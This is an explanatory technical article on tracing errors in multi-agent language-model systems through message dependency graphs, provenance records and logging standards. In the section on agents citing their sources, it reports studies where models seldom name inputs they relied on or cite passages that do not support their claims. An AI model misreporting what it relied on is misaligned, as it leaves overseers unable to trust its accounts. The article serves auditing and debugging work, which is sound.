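# Tracing errors through the message graphs of multi-agent AI systems

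## Agents, messages and the difference between an origin and a path

A multi-agent system is a group of software agents that work on one task and exchange messages. In newer systems, each *agent* is a large language model (a program that responds to text with text) with a role, instructions and often tools, such as a search engine or a way to run code. The agents act in turns. One might look up facts, another calculate from them, another criticise the calculation and a last one write the answer. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, describe this division of labour as a way around the limits of a single model, whose instructions and goals start to conflict as its task grows. The drawback, they write, is that one local error, such as an invented fact or a message to the wrong recipient, can spread through successive rounds until its source is hard to see.

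Error tracing tries to recover that history by finding the step where the error entered and the route by which it reached the result. These two tasks are easily confused. Finding the entry point lets an engineer repair one agent, and finding the route as well lets them identify which other outputs rest on the same mistake.

### Why the order of a log is not enough

A *step* is one invocation of one agent, with the input it received and the output it produced. A *trace* is the record of all steps in one run of the system. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a collection of 184 annotated failures. In its formal model, exactly one agent acts at a time, so a trace is a numbered sequence of steps.

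Suppose a company asks five agents whether to reorder a part today. The warehouse report lists 1,240 units. The company sells 400 a week and the supplier takes three weeks to deliver, so the stock will last 3.1 weeks and the order should go out at once. The agents get it wrong:

| Step | Agent | Draws on | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retriever | the warehouse report | 12,400 units in stock (a misreading of 1,240) |
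| 2 | First analyst | step 1 | The stock will last 31 weeks |
| 3 | Second analyst | step 1 | 11,200 units would remain when an order placed today arrived |
| 4 | Critic | steps 2 and 3 | Two analyses agree that stock is ample |
| 5 | Writer | steps 2 and 4 | Do not order now |

A log of this run has five lines in order of time, but that order doesn't show which earlier outputs each agent used. The second analyst's output comes straight after the first analyst's, although the second analyst never received the first's output. The writer's advice rests directly on step 2, three lines further up. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that a raw trace preserves the sequence of actions but does not explicitly record who produced a piece of information and who reused it.

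The gap widens as runs get longer. *GraphTracer* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a search task in which an agent fetches outdated data at step 2. Agents at steps 6, 9 and 13 use their input correctly and pass the data on. The error becomes visible only at step 18, when another agent compares the old data with newer data and finds a contradiction. An investigator who looks only at the order of events will tend to blame step 18, because it is the first step where anything looks wrong.

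### The message dependency graph

The remedy is to draw the dependencies explicitly in a *message dependency graph*, which has one node for each step's output and an arrow from each output to every later output whose step received or used it. The stock example has six arrows: 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→4, 2→5 and 4→5. Three routes lead from the retriever to the writer (1→2→5, 1→2→4→5 and 1→3→4→5). The writer therefore receives two messages that support each other but both depend on one reading of one number, which the order of the log would not show.

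"Received or used" covers two different relations. An *exposure edge* means that the message was in the input from which an agent produced the later output. A *use edge* means that the later output drew on the message, so a different message could have changed it. All six edges in the example are use edges, but if the writer had skimmed the first analyst's message and relied wholly on the critic, 2→5 would be only an exposure edge. Exposure can be checked against the record, if one was kept, but use is a claim about what would have happened otherwise and has to be established separately.

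Published definitions of an arrow vary. In *GraphTracer*, an arrow requires the later output to cite the earlier one. Liao and colleagues draw an arrow where a later step uses information that an earlier step produced, and they don't treat adjacency in time as evidence of such use. *DeFA* (2026), another method for diagnosing failures, combines relations that follow from the system's conventions, such as the one between a tool request and its result, with semantic dependencies between messages. Two graphs of the same run can therefore have different arrows without either being wrong.

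Agents also take more than one turn. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most agent systems in production are graphs with loops, which send control back to an earlier point for a retry or a refinement. Suppose the writer returns its draft to the first analyst, who revises the forecast and sends it back. In a diagram with one node per agent, the analyst and the writer now depend on each other, so the diagram can't show which of them passed an error to the other.

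Unrolling removes the loop. The analyst's turns are steps 2 and 6, and the writer's are steps 5 and 7, so the circle becomes a line, 2→5→6→7. In general, every arrow runs from a lower step number to a higher one, so following the arrows can never lead back to the starting node. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models error propagation this way, with a separate node for each invocation and the feedback rounds laid out in the order they ran.

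Shared files need to be unrolled too. If three agents keep rewriting one plan, a single node for the plan puts a cycle back into the graph. *WeaveMX* (2026), a system for running teams of agents that produce digital assets, unrolls its cyclic design into a growing graph as it runs. It records each version of a file as a separate, unchanging node, alongside the timed invocations that read or wrote it. Unrolling spreads an agent's recurring fault across many nodes, so each node should carry the agent's name as well as the time and content, as in *GraphTracer*.

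### Origin, carrier, amplifier, symptom and decisive error

Once we have the graph, we can say what part a step played in a failure. An *origin* is a step that introduced an error not present in what it received. In the stock example, the origin is step 1, because the warehouse report it received was correct.

The clause about what the step received matters because an error can originate after the step that supplied the information. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives a real case from a question about which birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart. A piece of code correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and that pair went into the final answer. The origin of the error is the agent that misread the result, although tracing the information to its source leads to the code.

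A *carrier* passes on an error it received and adds none of its own. Both analysts are carriers. Their outputs contain new false statements (31 weeks and 11,200 units), but their arithmetic is correct and the error comes entirely from their inputs. Liao and colleagues similarly count a later wrong step as a carrier unless it introduces a new error, substantially transforms the old one or makes a consequential decision about how the run proceeds.

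An *amplifier* is a step or junction after which the error is larger, more widely spread or more firmly asserted than before. The fork after step 1 spreads the error more widely, because one wrong message becomes the basis of two analyses. Step 4 makes the error more firmly asserted. The critic correctly reports that the two analyses agree, but this is misleading because agreement normally counts as evidence, and these analyses agree only because they share a source. A step can therefore amplify an error without stating anything false. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related case in which the later stages of a sequential pipeline of agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance.

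A natural measure of amplification is the *gain*, the size of the error leaving a step, path or system divided by the size of the error that entered it. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) uses a version of this ratio in which values above one mean growth, values near one mean preservation and values below one mean shrinkage. Errors do sometimes shrink, and Yu and colleagues treat correction by a downstream agent as one of the ordinary outcomes. But the ratio means little until one defines "size". At step 4 the stock figure behind the analyses is no more wrong than it was at step 1, so the gain is one if size means the error in the figure, even though confidence in the figure has risen.

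The *symptom* is the step at which the failure becomes visible, here the writer's advice at step 5. It may be far from the origin. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) located both points in 95 failed runs. In the 88 runs that came from Who&When, the median distance between them was 5.5 steps, or about two thirds of the run.

The fifth term comes from the benchmarks and works differently, because it depends on a hypothetical repair. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write $Z(\tau)=1$ if a run $\tau$ fails and $Z(\tau)=0$ if it succeeds. Take a mistake by agent $i$ at time $t$, replace it with a correct action, leave everything before it alone, and let the later actions change to suit. This gives a modified run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is decisive if

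$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0.$$

A failed run may contain several mistakes, any one of which, if corrected, would have turned the run into a success. In the benchmark, the *decisive error* is the earliest of these. In the stock example, it is also the origin.

A small change to the example puts the origin and the decisive error at different steps. Suppose the second analyst receives the warehouse report as well as the retriever's message, and wrongly takes the delivery time to be one week instead of three. If we repair step 1 and run the rest again, the first analyst finds 3.1 weeks of stock. The second, still counting on delivery within a week, finds that 840 units would be left when the order arrived, and sees no hurry. The critic has no conflict to report, and the writer again advises waiting. Repairing step 2 doesn't help either, because the first analyst correctly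 used the only figure it had. Step 3 is the earliest step where a repair works, because a careful analyst there would have used the right delivery time and noticed that the warehouse report lists 1,240 units. The critic would then have had two conflicting analyses, and the writer would have had a reason to check. The misread figure now has its origin at step 1, a carrier at step 2, an amplifier at step 4 and its symptom at step 5, while the decisive error is at step 3, which is also the origin of the delivery-time error.

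This answer depends on how the definition treats the actions that follow a repaired step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues specify that these actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, that would also correct the second analyst's delivery time once step 1 was right, and the decisive error would move back to step 1. Liao and colleagues let the run continue after the repair without further correction, which gives step 3. The two readings give different answers whenever a run contains a second, independent error.

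Wang and colleagues found a second independent fault that also reached the failure in 26 of their 95 runs. They compared their origins with the decisive steps that human annotators had marked in the 88 Who&When runs, and the two coincided in 40. The origin came earlier in 37, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the marked step acted on it. It came later in the other 11, mostly because the agents repaired the error at the marked step and a different, uncorrected error caused the failure. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because a language model located the origins and the study includes no check of its agreement with human annotators. The explanations for the mismatch are more solid because they follow from the definitions. The origin is where the state of the run first went wrong, while the decisive step is where a repair would have been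 enough to prevent the failure.

### Older forms of the idea

Computer scientists distinguished order in time from causal influence long before language models. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) defines "happened before" without using clocks, for networks of computers whose clocks never agree perfectly. Event *a* happened before event *b* if both belong to the same process and *a* comes first, if *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from *a* to *b*. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Lamport interprets "*a* happened before *b*" to mean that *a* can causally affect *b*.

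This relation can be used to rule out influence. Steps 2 and 3 of the stock example are concurrent, so neither can have influenced the other, whichever the log prints first. The relation is less useful for showing actual influence, because it counts everything a process did earlier as coming before everything it does later. For language-model agents, this often overstates the influence of earlier turns on later ones. The model itself keeps nothing between calls, so an agent's first turn can affect its second only through what the system has stored and supplies again.

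The practice of working backward from a wrong value comes from program slicing. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) defines a slice as what remains of a program after deleting statements without changing the values of chosen variables at a chosen point. A programmer who sees a wrong total can then ignore code that doesn't affect it. Weiser also proved that no algorithm can always find the smallest slice, because it would have to determine whether arbitrary code ever finishes. Practical slicers therefore keep every statement that might affect the chosen values, including some that don't.

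Weiser's slices cover every possible run of a program. *Dynamic Program Slicing* (Korel and Laski, 1988) restricts the slice to one run on one input, which is what a trace records. The result can be much more precise. Korel and Laski's example is a sorting program of fifteen numbered instructions, run on the numbers 2 and 4. Because these are already in order, the slice for the final value of the second number contains only the instruction that reads the input and the one that prints the output. To tell apart repeated executions of one instruction, Korel and Laski label each with its position in the run, so instruction 3 appears at position 3 and again at position 14. Unrolling an agent's turns into separate nodes distinguishes them in the same way.

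Researchers tracing computer intrusions applied these ideas to logs of real events. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2005) describes BackTracker, a tool that records how processes and files on a computer affect one another. An administrator gives it a starting point, such as a suspiciously altered file, and it reads the log in reverse to build a graph, adding only events that could have affected an object already in the graph early enough to matter. If one process writes to a file at time 11, for example, the write can't have affected another process that had already read the file at time 10. On a machine that King and Chen set up as bait in 2003, the graph led from a suspicious program back through a command shell to the web server through which the attacker had entered. King and Chen claim only that the chains of events in such a graph could have caused what the administrator noticed,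 and they leave the administrator to work out which ones did.

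## Recording what each agent sent, received and stored

King and Chen could trace an intrusion back to a web server because a log of the relevant events already existed when the administrator began investigating. Agent systems also need to record events as they happen, because what a step received is lost once the model has answered unless the surrounding software saves it.

### What to record at each step

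A message dependency graph needs six items. The table shows them for the stock example, in which the retriever misread 1,240 units as 12,400.

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A stable identifier for every message, which stays with the text when another agent forwards or quotes it | If the critic quotes the first analyst, finding that sentence in the writer's input no longer proves that the writer received the analyst's own message. The arrow 2→5 disappears. |
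| The exact input the model saw | With no record of inputs, all six arrows disappear. With a record only of what other agents sent, false arrows can appear. |
| The output | Without step 3's output, 1→3 and 3→4 disappear, and so does the evidence that both analyses rest on one source. |
| Tool calls and their results | The arrow from the warehouse report into step 1 disappears. A misread report then looks the same as a wrong report. |
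| The versions of the model and its instructions | No arrow between messages disappears, but a mistake in the instructions looks like the agent's own, and nobody can rerun the step faithfully. |
| Every read and write of shared memory or files, with the version | If the retriever leaves its figure in a shared file instead of sending it, 1→2 and 1→3 disappear. |

The exact input to a model can differ from the messages sent to it. Before each call, software assembles the input from instructions, messages and stored notes. A model accepts only a limited amount of text, so the software may drop older messages or replace them with a summary. Suppose it drops the first analyst's message to make room in the writer's input. A log of sent messages still shows 2→5, although the writer received only the critic's report. If another model call condenses steps 2 and 4 into a summary, that call is also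 a step and needs its own node, so that a mistake in the summary isn't attributed to the writer.

The version of the instructions matters for a similar reason. In the modified example, the second analyst wrongly took the delivery time to be one week. If that figure came from an outdated line in its instructions, the company should correct the instructions, because replacing the model would not fix the error.

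Shared memory is harder to trace than messages because it has no addressee. Suppose the retriever misreads 1,240 as 12,400 and writes the wrong figure to a file, where both analysts read it. A log of messages alone shows no common source for the analysts' figure, so their agreement looks like independent confirmation. Logging reads and writes restores the missing links, but the log also needs to record which version of the file each analyst read. If the retriever later corrects the file and the log gives only its name, an investigator will find 1,240 there, and it would seem that the analysts had misread it.

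*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, gives a longer checklist. For each write to memory, it lists the writer, time, source and supporting evidence, and for each update, the previous version and the reason for the change. For each retrieval from memory, it lists the query, the items returned, their ranking and the step that used them. For messages between agents, it adds the evidence cited, the task delegated and whether anyone verified the content.

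### The W3C vocabulary for provenance

*Provenance* is the history of how a piece of data came about. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), which is endorsed by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, sets out a general vocabulary for provenance with three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a message. An *activity* happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. In the stock example, each message is an entity, each step is an activity, and the retriever and the other AI agents are agents in the PROV-DM sense.

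Four relations do most of the work:

- **used** links an activity to an entity it took in. Step 2 used message 1.
- **wasGeneratedBy** links an entity to the activity that produced it. Message 1 was generated by step 1.
- **wasInformedBy** links two activities when one used something the other generated, without specifying what. Step 2 was informed by step 1.
- **wasDerivedFrom** links an entity to an earlier one that it transforms, updates or builds on. Message 2 was derived from message 1.

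These relations point from the later item to the earlier one, opposite to the arrows in a message dependency graph. Their names can also be misleading, because *used* together with *wasGeneratedBy* gives only an exposure edge, while a use edge is closer to *wasDerivedFrom*. Moreau and Missier illustrate the difference with a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. A chain of use and generation is therefore necessary for derivation but not sufficient. Engineers can record a use edge in PROV-DM, but by design it doesn't specify how to establish that one exists.

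The vocabulary handles changing files well. Moreau and Missier treat a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge as two entities, because each entity has a fixed location. Each version of a shared file is likewise a separate entity, as in *WeaveMX*, so the retriever's correction doesn't change the version that the analysts read.

### PROV-AGENT

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV with terms for prompts (the text given to a model) and model calls. In this extension, an AI agent is a subtype of PROV's agent, and each tool execution or model call is an activity. A model call *used* a prompt and a particular model and generated a response, which the record attributes to the agent. The relation *wasInformedBy* links a tool execution to the model calls it relied on. The same graph includes ordinary computing tasks and their data, so a query can trace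 an agent's decision back to a sensor reading.

Recording this takes little extra code. Once a programmer marks a tool function, the software records the function's inputs and outputs whenever it runs. A wrapper around the language model records the prompt, the response, and the model's name and settings. The links to data come from the function's declared inputs. If the function opens a file that isn't among those inputs, the file's text would appear in the stored prompt without a link to the file, unless someone instrumented the file access too.

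Souza and colleagues demonstrate the system on a workflow that imitates one under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a metal 3D printer builds parts layer by layer. For each layer, a physics model uses sensor data to simulate the effects of possible control decisions. Another program scores the options, and an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o picks one. Each choice informs the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so one bad choice can affect a lot of later work.

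They describe five queries on the resulting graph:

1. What is the full lineage of a decision, back to the first input?
2. What did the agent decide at layer 2, from which options and with what reasoning?
3. Which prompt and response lay behind a surprising decision?
4. How did a decision influence later activities?
5. Where did erroneous data originate, and how did it spread?

The last query comes closest to error tracing, but it starts only after someone has identified a faulty decision. It then collects what lies upstream and downstream, and a person still has to work out which upstream item was wrong. Souza and colleagues' example has one analysis agent making successive decisions, rather than several agents exchanging messages. The implementation stores only the agent's identifier and name, although the data model can also hold the versions of the agent's tools. PROV-AGENT shows that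 engineers can record and query such a graph across sensors, simulations and language models, but the paper reports no accuracy figures, so it doesn't establish how often the graph leads them to the right origin.

### Nine relations and how to establish them

Wang, Zhang and colleagues refine the PROV relations and add some that compare the content of two items. They arrive at nine:

| Relation | Meaning | How to establish it |
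|---|---|---|
| Use | The system supplied an item to a step | Read it from the log |
| Generate | A step produced an item | Read it from the log |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | Read it from the log if the store numbers its versions; otherwise match successive items |
| Trigger | Something caused a later step to happen at all | Read it from the log if software starts the step automatically; otherwise rerun without the cause |
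| Depend-on | The step would have behaved differently if the item had been absent or different | Rerun with a change, or track the flow of information |
| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | Compare the contents, or take the agent's word |
| Support | Accepting one item gives good reason to accept another | Ask a person or model to judge, or take the agent's word |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | As for Support |
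| Invalidate | A later item with enough authority makes an earlier one unusable | As for Support |

Here too, *Use* means exposure, and *Depend-on* is the relation closest to a use edge. The survey ranks an agent's own statement as the weakest kind of evidence because a model can cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions.

Separating *Derive* from *Support* helps to distinguish the message that introduced an error from those that passed it on. The retriever's message derives from the warehouse report, but the report doesn't support it, because a count of 1,240 units gives no reason to believe there are 12,400. The error therefore entered at the retriever's message. The first analyst's message derives from the retriever's and is supported by it, since 12,400 units at 400 a week would last 31 weeks. Finding where an error entered requires judging at each arrow whether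 the source supports the message derived from it, and logs don't contain that judgement.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a team that already logs every step gains none of the missing relations by logging every token (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), because no log, however detailed, can establish *Depend-on*. They would rather spend the budget on the ability to rerun steps and on a written procedure for judging support. This advice holds only if the log of each step includes the exact input. If the software had cut a message from the writer's original input, rerunning the writer with that message would test a different run.

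### What standard monitoring tools record

Many companies will look for this information first in the monitoring tools they already run. OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardises how software reports on its own operation. Its basic unit is the *span*, a timed record of one operation. When one operation calls another, the second span is nested inside the first. Greptime (2026), a database company, points out that older tracing had spans for web requests and database queries but none for invoking an agent, and that the newer conventions add one.

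Nesting shows which operation called which, and that is different from who read what. If a coordinating program calls the five agents of the stock example in turn, their spans are siblings under one parent, and the nesting contains none of the six arrows. Those have to come from the fields inside each span. The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets these levels for the main ones:

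| Level | Fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, provider of the model |
| Required when available | Identifier of the conversation, name of the requested model |
| Recommended | Identifier of the response, model that answered, token counts, settings such as temperature |
| Only if the user opts in | System instructions, input messages, output messages, tool definitions, tool arguments and results |

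So by default the log of the stock run has five entries with times, model names and token counts, but no arrows. The software that produces these records follows the same rule in practice. In the library for OpenAI's models, which Greptime describes as the most mature of its kind, users must switch on the capture of prompts and responses.

Opting in recovers most of what is missing. The conventions require input messages to be recorded in the order the software sent them to the model, so the record is close to the exact input. But they also let the recording software filter or shorten messages, so an engineer has to check that setting before concluding that text missing from the record was missing from the input. A bigger gap is that the list of fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has no identifier for an individual message within an input, though it has identifiers for agents, conversations,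 responses and tool calls. An engineer can match a tool result to its request because both carry the same identifier, but to link one agent's output to another's input, they must match the text or add an identifier of their own.

These conventions are still changing. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software company TrueFoundry, that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and that they now also cover memory operations. On 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. A company that builds its tracing on them should expect field names to change and store the conventions' version with each log.

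### Storage and private data

OpenTelemetry's reasons for its default are the cost of storage, regulation, and the need to give some people access to operational data and others access to user data.

The cost depends heavily on how one stores the inputs. Suppose 100 steps each produce a message of 500 tokens, and every step reads all earlier messages. The outputs come to 50,000 tokens. The inputs come to

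$$500 \times \frac{100 \times 99}{2} = 2{,}475{,}000$$

tokens, almost fifty times as much, and nearly all of it is repetition. Storing each message once and giving every step an ordered list of identifiers removes the repetition. The list must also note any cuts and summaries, or the log will again show what other agents sent instead of what the model saw.

Private data are harder to handle, because prompts and tool results can contain customers' details, confidential documents and passwords, and a complete trace gathers them in one place. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access rules and putting only a reference on the span, though the April version had no common format for these references. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also recommend encrypting the data, limiting how long they are kept, and showing each reader only the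 parts they need.

A company can also delete the text of a message and keep its identifier and its arrows. In the stock example, an investigator would still see that both analyses depend on the retriever's message, but not that the message contained the wrong number. They could use the graph to find where an error might have travelled, but not to confirm that it did.

### Altered logs and agents outside the company

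An engineer who debugs their own system can usually trust its log. An auditor or customer has to read a log kept by someone else, who perhaps has a reason to change it. If the retriever's operator replaces 12,400 with 1,240 in the stored output, the log will make it look as if the two analysts misread the figure. None of the 27 entries in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' table of representative systems mentions signed traces or any other way to detect changes. Such protection is evidently not routine, although the survey relies largely on published descriptions and a hand-picked set of works, so it may have missed undocumented protection or better systems.

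A well-known remedy is to store a cryptographic fingerprint with each record, computed from that record and the previous fingerprint, and to deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside party. Any later change to a record then breaks the chain of fingerprints. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that protecting only a trace's structure (its nodes, arrows and order) may be enough, because this avoids revealing private content. In the stock example, this would expose the deletion of a step but miss the altered figure. Even full protection shows only that nobody changed the record after writing it, so it would not detect an arrow that was wrong from the start.

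The records also have gaps when different organisations run the agents. Suppose both analysts belong to outside firms. The company can record what it sent to each firm and what came back, but each firm appears in the graph as a single node. If the first firm's agent used an outdated internal file, the error will seem to originate at step 2, and the company can trace it no further. If both firms bought the same faulty sales forecast, their analyses will look independent even though they share a source. The firms would have to share their records, or at least the identifiers of their sources, because the company can't fill these gaps by improving its own logging.

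Even a single model call can have this problem. Some providers keep the conversation history on their own servers, so the caller may have a conversation identifier without knowing exactly what text the model received. According to OpenTelemetry, the recorded provider may also differ from the actual one, because some services pass requests to models hosted elsewhere.

### Messages that are not text

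In some experimental systems, agents send each other internal model states instead of text. These states are arrays of numbers that a model computes while reading, and sending them saves the receiving model from processing the same words again. A log can still record an identifier, a sender and a receiver for each message, so the graph still includes the exposure edge, but nobody can read the message and notice that it contains the figure 12,400.

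The storage cost also rises steeply. Take a model with 80 layers that keeps two sets of 8 × 128 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes per number. One token then takes up

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680$$

bytes, so a message of 100 tokens needs about 33 megabytes, against a few hundred bytes as text. An engineer could instead save the text from which the sender computed the state and recompute it when needed. That requires the same model version and settings, and it fails if the sender produced the state without any corresponding text.

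### The record-keeping duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to allow events to be recorded automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, help monitor the system once it is on the market, and help the organisation using the system to monitor its operation. Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

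The original text applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that EU safety law already covered. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The consolidated text gives the current dates.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention messages between agents or links between them. It lists minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, a chronological log of the relevant events could satisfy the wording even if an investigator couldn't tell from it which agent had relied on which message.

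## Deciding which received messages an output drew on

Even a log that preserves every agent's exact input shows only what each agent could have used. In the stock example, the first analyst sent the writer a message, the writer's input contained it, and it affected the writer's advice. Logs often merge these three facts, but a message can be sent without entering the writer's input, or enter it without affecting the advice.

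A message can be sent but never reach the model. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes an agent whose software deleted a third of all tool results while 93% of the model's context window was empty, choosing what to delete by position, regardless of value. A message can also reach the model and make no difference. *AgentSoV* (2026) describes a web-browsing agent that returns correct information to a coding agent, which largely ignores it or already has the same evidence from elsewhere.

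### Dependency explosion

Exposure edges alone say little when agents share a long history. If each of 50 steps sees everything before it, the graph has

$$\frac{50 \times 49}{2} = 1{,}225$$

arrows, and every step lies upstream of every later one. An investigator who follows the arrows back from a failure gets the whole run. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, built such full-history graphs for 126 failed runs from Who&When and points out that their number of arrows and their depth follow entirely from the number of steps. The graph adds nothing to the length of the log.

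There are far fewer use edges than exposure edges. In *GraphTracer*, Zhang and colleagues report about half as many nodes as steps and 2.5 edges per node, so a 50-step run would have 25 nodes and about 62 edges. Much of the reduction comes from dropping outputs that no later step cited. Linking each of the 25 remaining nodes to every earlier one would still give 300 edges, so the citation rule keeps about a fifth of those. A small graph is easier to search, but its size is not evidence that its edges are correct.

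Investigators of computer intrusions call this problem *dependency explosion*. A mail program that stays open all day may read 500 messages and then save one attachment. A log of the program's reads and writes can't show which message contained the attachment, so a tool like King and Chen's has to link the attachment to all 500.

Forensic researchers have tried several remedies. One divides a long-running program into units of work, such as handling one message, and links each output only to the inputs of its own unit. The equivalent for agents is to give each step only the messages it needs, which leaves fewer exposure edges to judge. Another remedy marks data as it enters a program and follows the marks from instruction to instruction. This is precise but slow, and it works poorly inside a language model because almost any input word can affect any output word, so the marks spread to everything.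 A third ranks links by how unusual they are, but it can rank an attack low if the attack uses only ordinary events.

For agents, that leaves four main ways to find use edges:

| Method | What it needs | Cost | Typical false arrow | Typical missing arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cites its sources | Message identifiers in the input and an instruction to cite them | A few extra tokens per step | The writer cites the first analyst but relied on the critic | The writer relies on the critic without citing it |
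| Another model infers the links | The text of the trace | One or more model calls per trace or step | Two steps discuss the same topic | The later step reworded what it used |
| A program matches copied values | The text, with file and tool names | Almost nothing | Both analysts mention sales of 400 a week, which they got from the task | "12,400 units" has become "31 weeks" |
| An engineer removes a message and reruns the step | The exact input and the same model | One or more model calls per arrow | An unsure agent changes its answer by chance | Two messages make the same point, so neither is needed |

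### Asking agents to cite their sources

*GraphTracer* gives every output an identifier and instructs each agent to cite the earlier outputs it is using. If the agents follow a fixed format, a program extracts the identifiers by pattern matching. Otherwise, an extra model call extracts them from free text. The method has to be set up before the run, and its accuracy depends on whether the agents correctly report what they used.

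Most of them don't. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven frontier models questions together with a user's suggested answer, and asked for a closing line naming whatever the answer relied on. They also asked each question without the suggestion, to find out whether it had mattered. When it had, nine of the eleven models named it in only 1% to 31% of cases. The other two cited more freely, but less selectively:

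| Model | Named the suggestion when it mattered | Named it when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |

The eleven models' accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of case, ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, and random guessing would get 0.50. For nine of these models, a graph built from such citations would lack most of its use edges. For GPT-5 mini, a citation would be almost no evidence that the output used the cited message.

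Older models also attach citations to answers that came from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested models that had been given passages to answer from. In the four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims that came from memory carried a citation, although the passages could not support them. The same models usually cited a correct passage when they did answer from the text, so an engineer can't tell from a citation's form whether the passage supports the claim.

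Both studies concern question answering by a single model. The nearest evidence from agents that exchange messages is in *Who Convinced Whom?*. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate, and interrupted each one right after it read the others' messages to make it answer immediately. Of the agents that went on to change their answer, 48.5% to 65.4%, depending on the model, already gave the new one when interrupted. The figure was 12.6% to 35.4% when agents reconsidered without seeing any messages. So in many debate turns the agent settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning, and a citation extracted from that reasoning may be a later justification.

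Training helps up to a point. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on their own answers, after correcting the closing line to match the rerun results. When the supplied information was another AI's answer, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.56 to 0.81. But when the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information and the other AI's answer was the one that mattered, the trained Qwen models named it in only 8% to 9% of cases. Conflicting messages are common in a team of agents, and an investigator often most needs to know which message prevailed in such cases.

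### Having another model infer the links

A second model can read the finished trace and decide which messages each step used. This works on old logs and doesn't rely on the agents' own reports. Liao and colleagues have a model draw the arrows and record what information passed along each one. A fixed rule then adds an arrow wherever an agent's reply immediately follows an instruction addressed to it, in case the model missed that link.

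The result depends on how the request is worded. *ASCon* (2026) instructs the model to draw an arrow if the later step reuses content from the earlier one, works within a goal or constraint that it set, or responds to it. Under this definition, a step that assigns roles at the start can have arrows to most of the run. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a narrower definition. It instructs the model to omit arrows by default and add one only if the later step would have reached a different conclusion without the earlier one. This suits its purpose of shortening training data. For error tracing, the broader definition is the safer starting point, because a missing arrow can hide the origin of the error, while a false one gives the investigator some extra reading.

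In *SearchAtlas*, Sang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well inferred arrows agree with human judgement. They studied single agents that search the web, and drew arrows from each query to the later queries and final answer that used its results. A model received one query at a time, along with all earlier queries and their results, and picked out that query's sources. Two people annotated 100 runs independently, and five authors settled the disputed arrows. On average, 89.5% of the model's arrows were in the human graph, and the model found 85.2% of the human arrows. For arrows that represent the use of retrieved evidence, which come closest to use edges, the figures were 79.7% and 79.1%.

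So roughly one evidence arrow in five is false and one in five is missing. Longer paths are more likely to have a missing arrow. If each arrow had a 79.1% chance of being found, independently of the others, the whole route 1→2→4→5 in the stock example would be found about half the time ($0.791^3 \approx 0.49$), and a route of five arrows less than a third of the time. False arrows tend to come from superficial similarity. While settling disputes, Sang and colleagues deleted arrows that rested only on shared generic words such as "profile", and they warn in their guidelines against linking queries merely because they share a topic.

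These annotators marked an arrow when they could see a contribution in the text, and nobody reran a query to check, so even full agreement with them would not establish use in the sense needed here. There seems to be no comparable measurement for traces of several agents exchanging messages. Zhao notes that no collection of agent runs has reliable labels, at scale, for what each step relied on.

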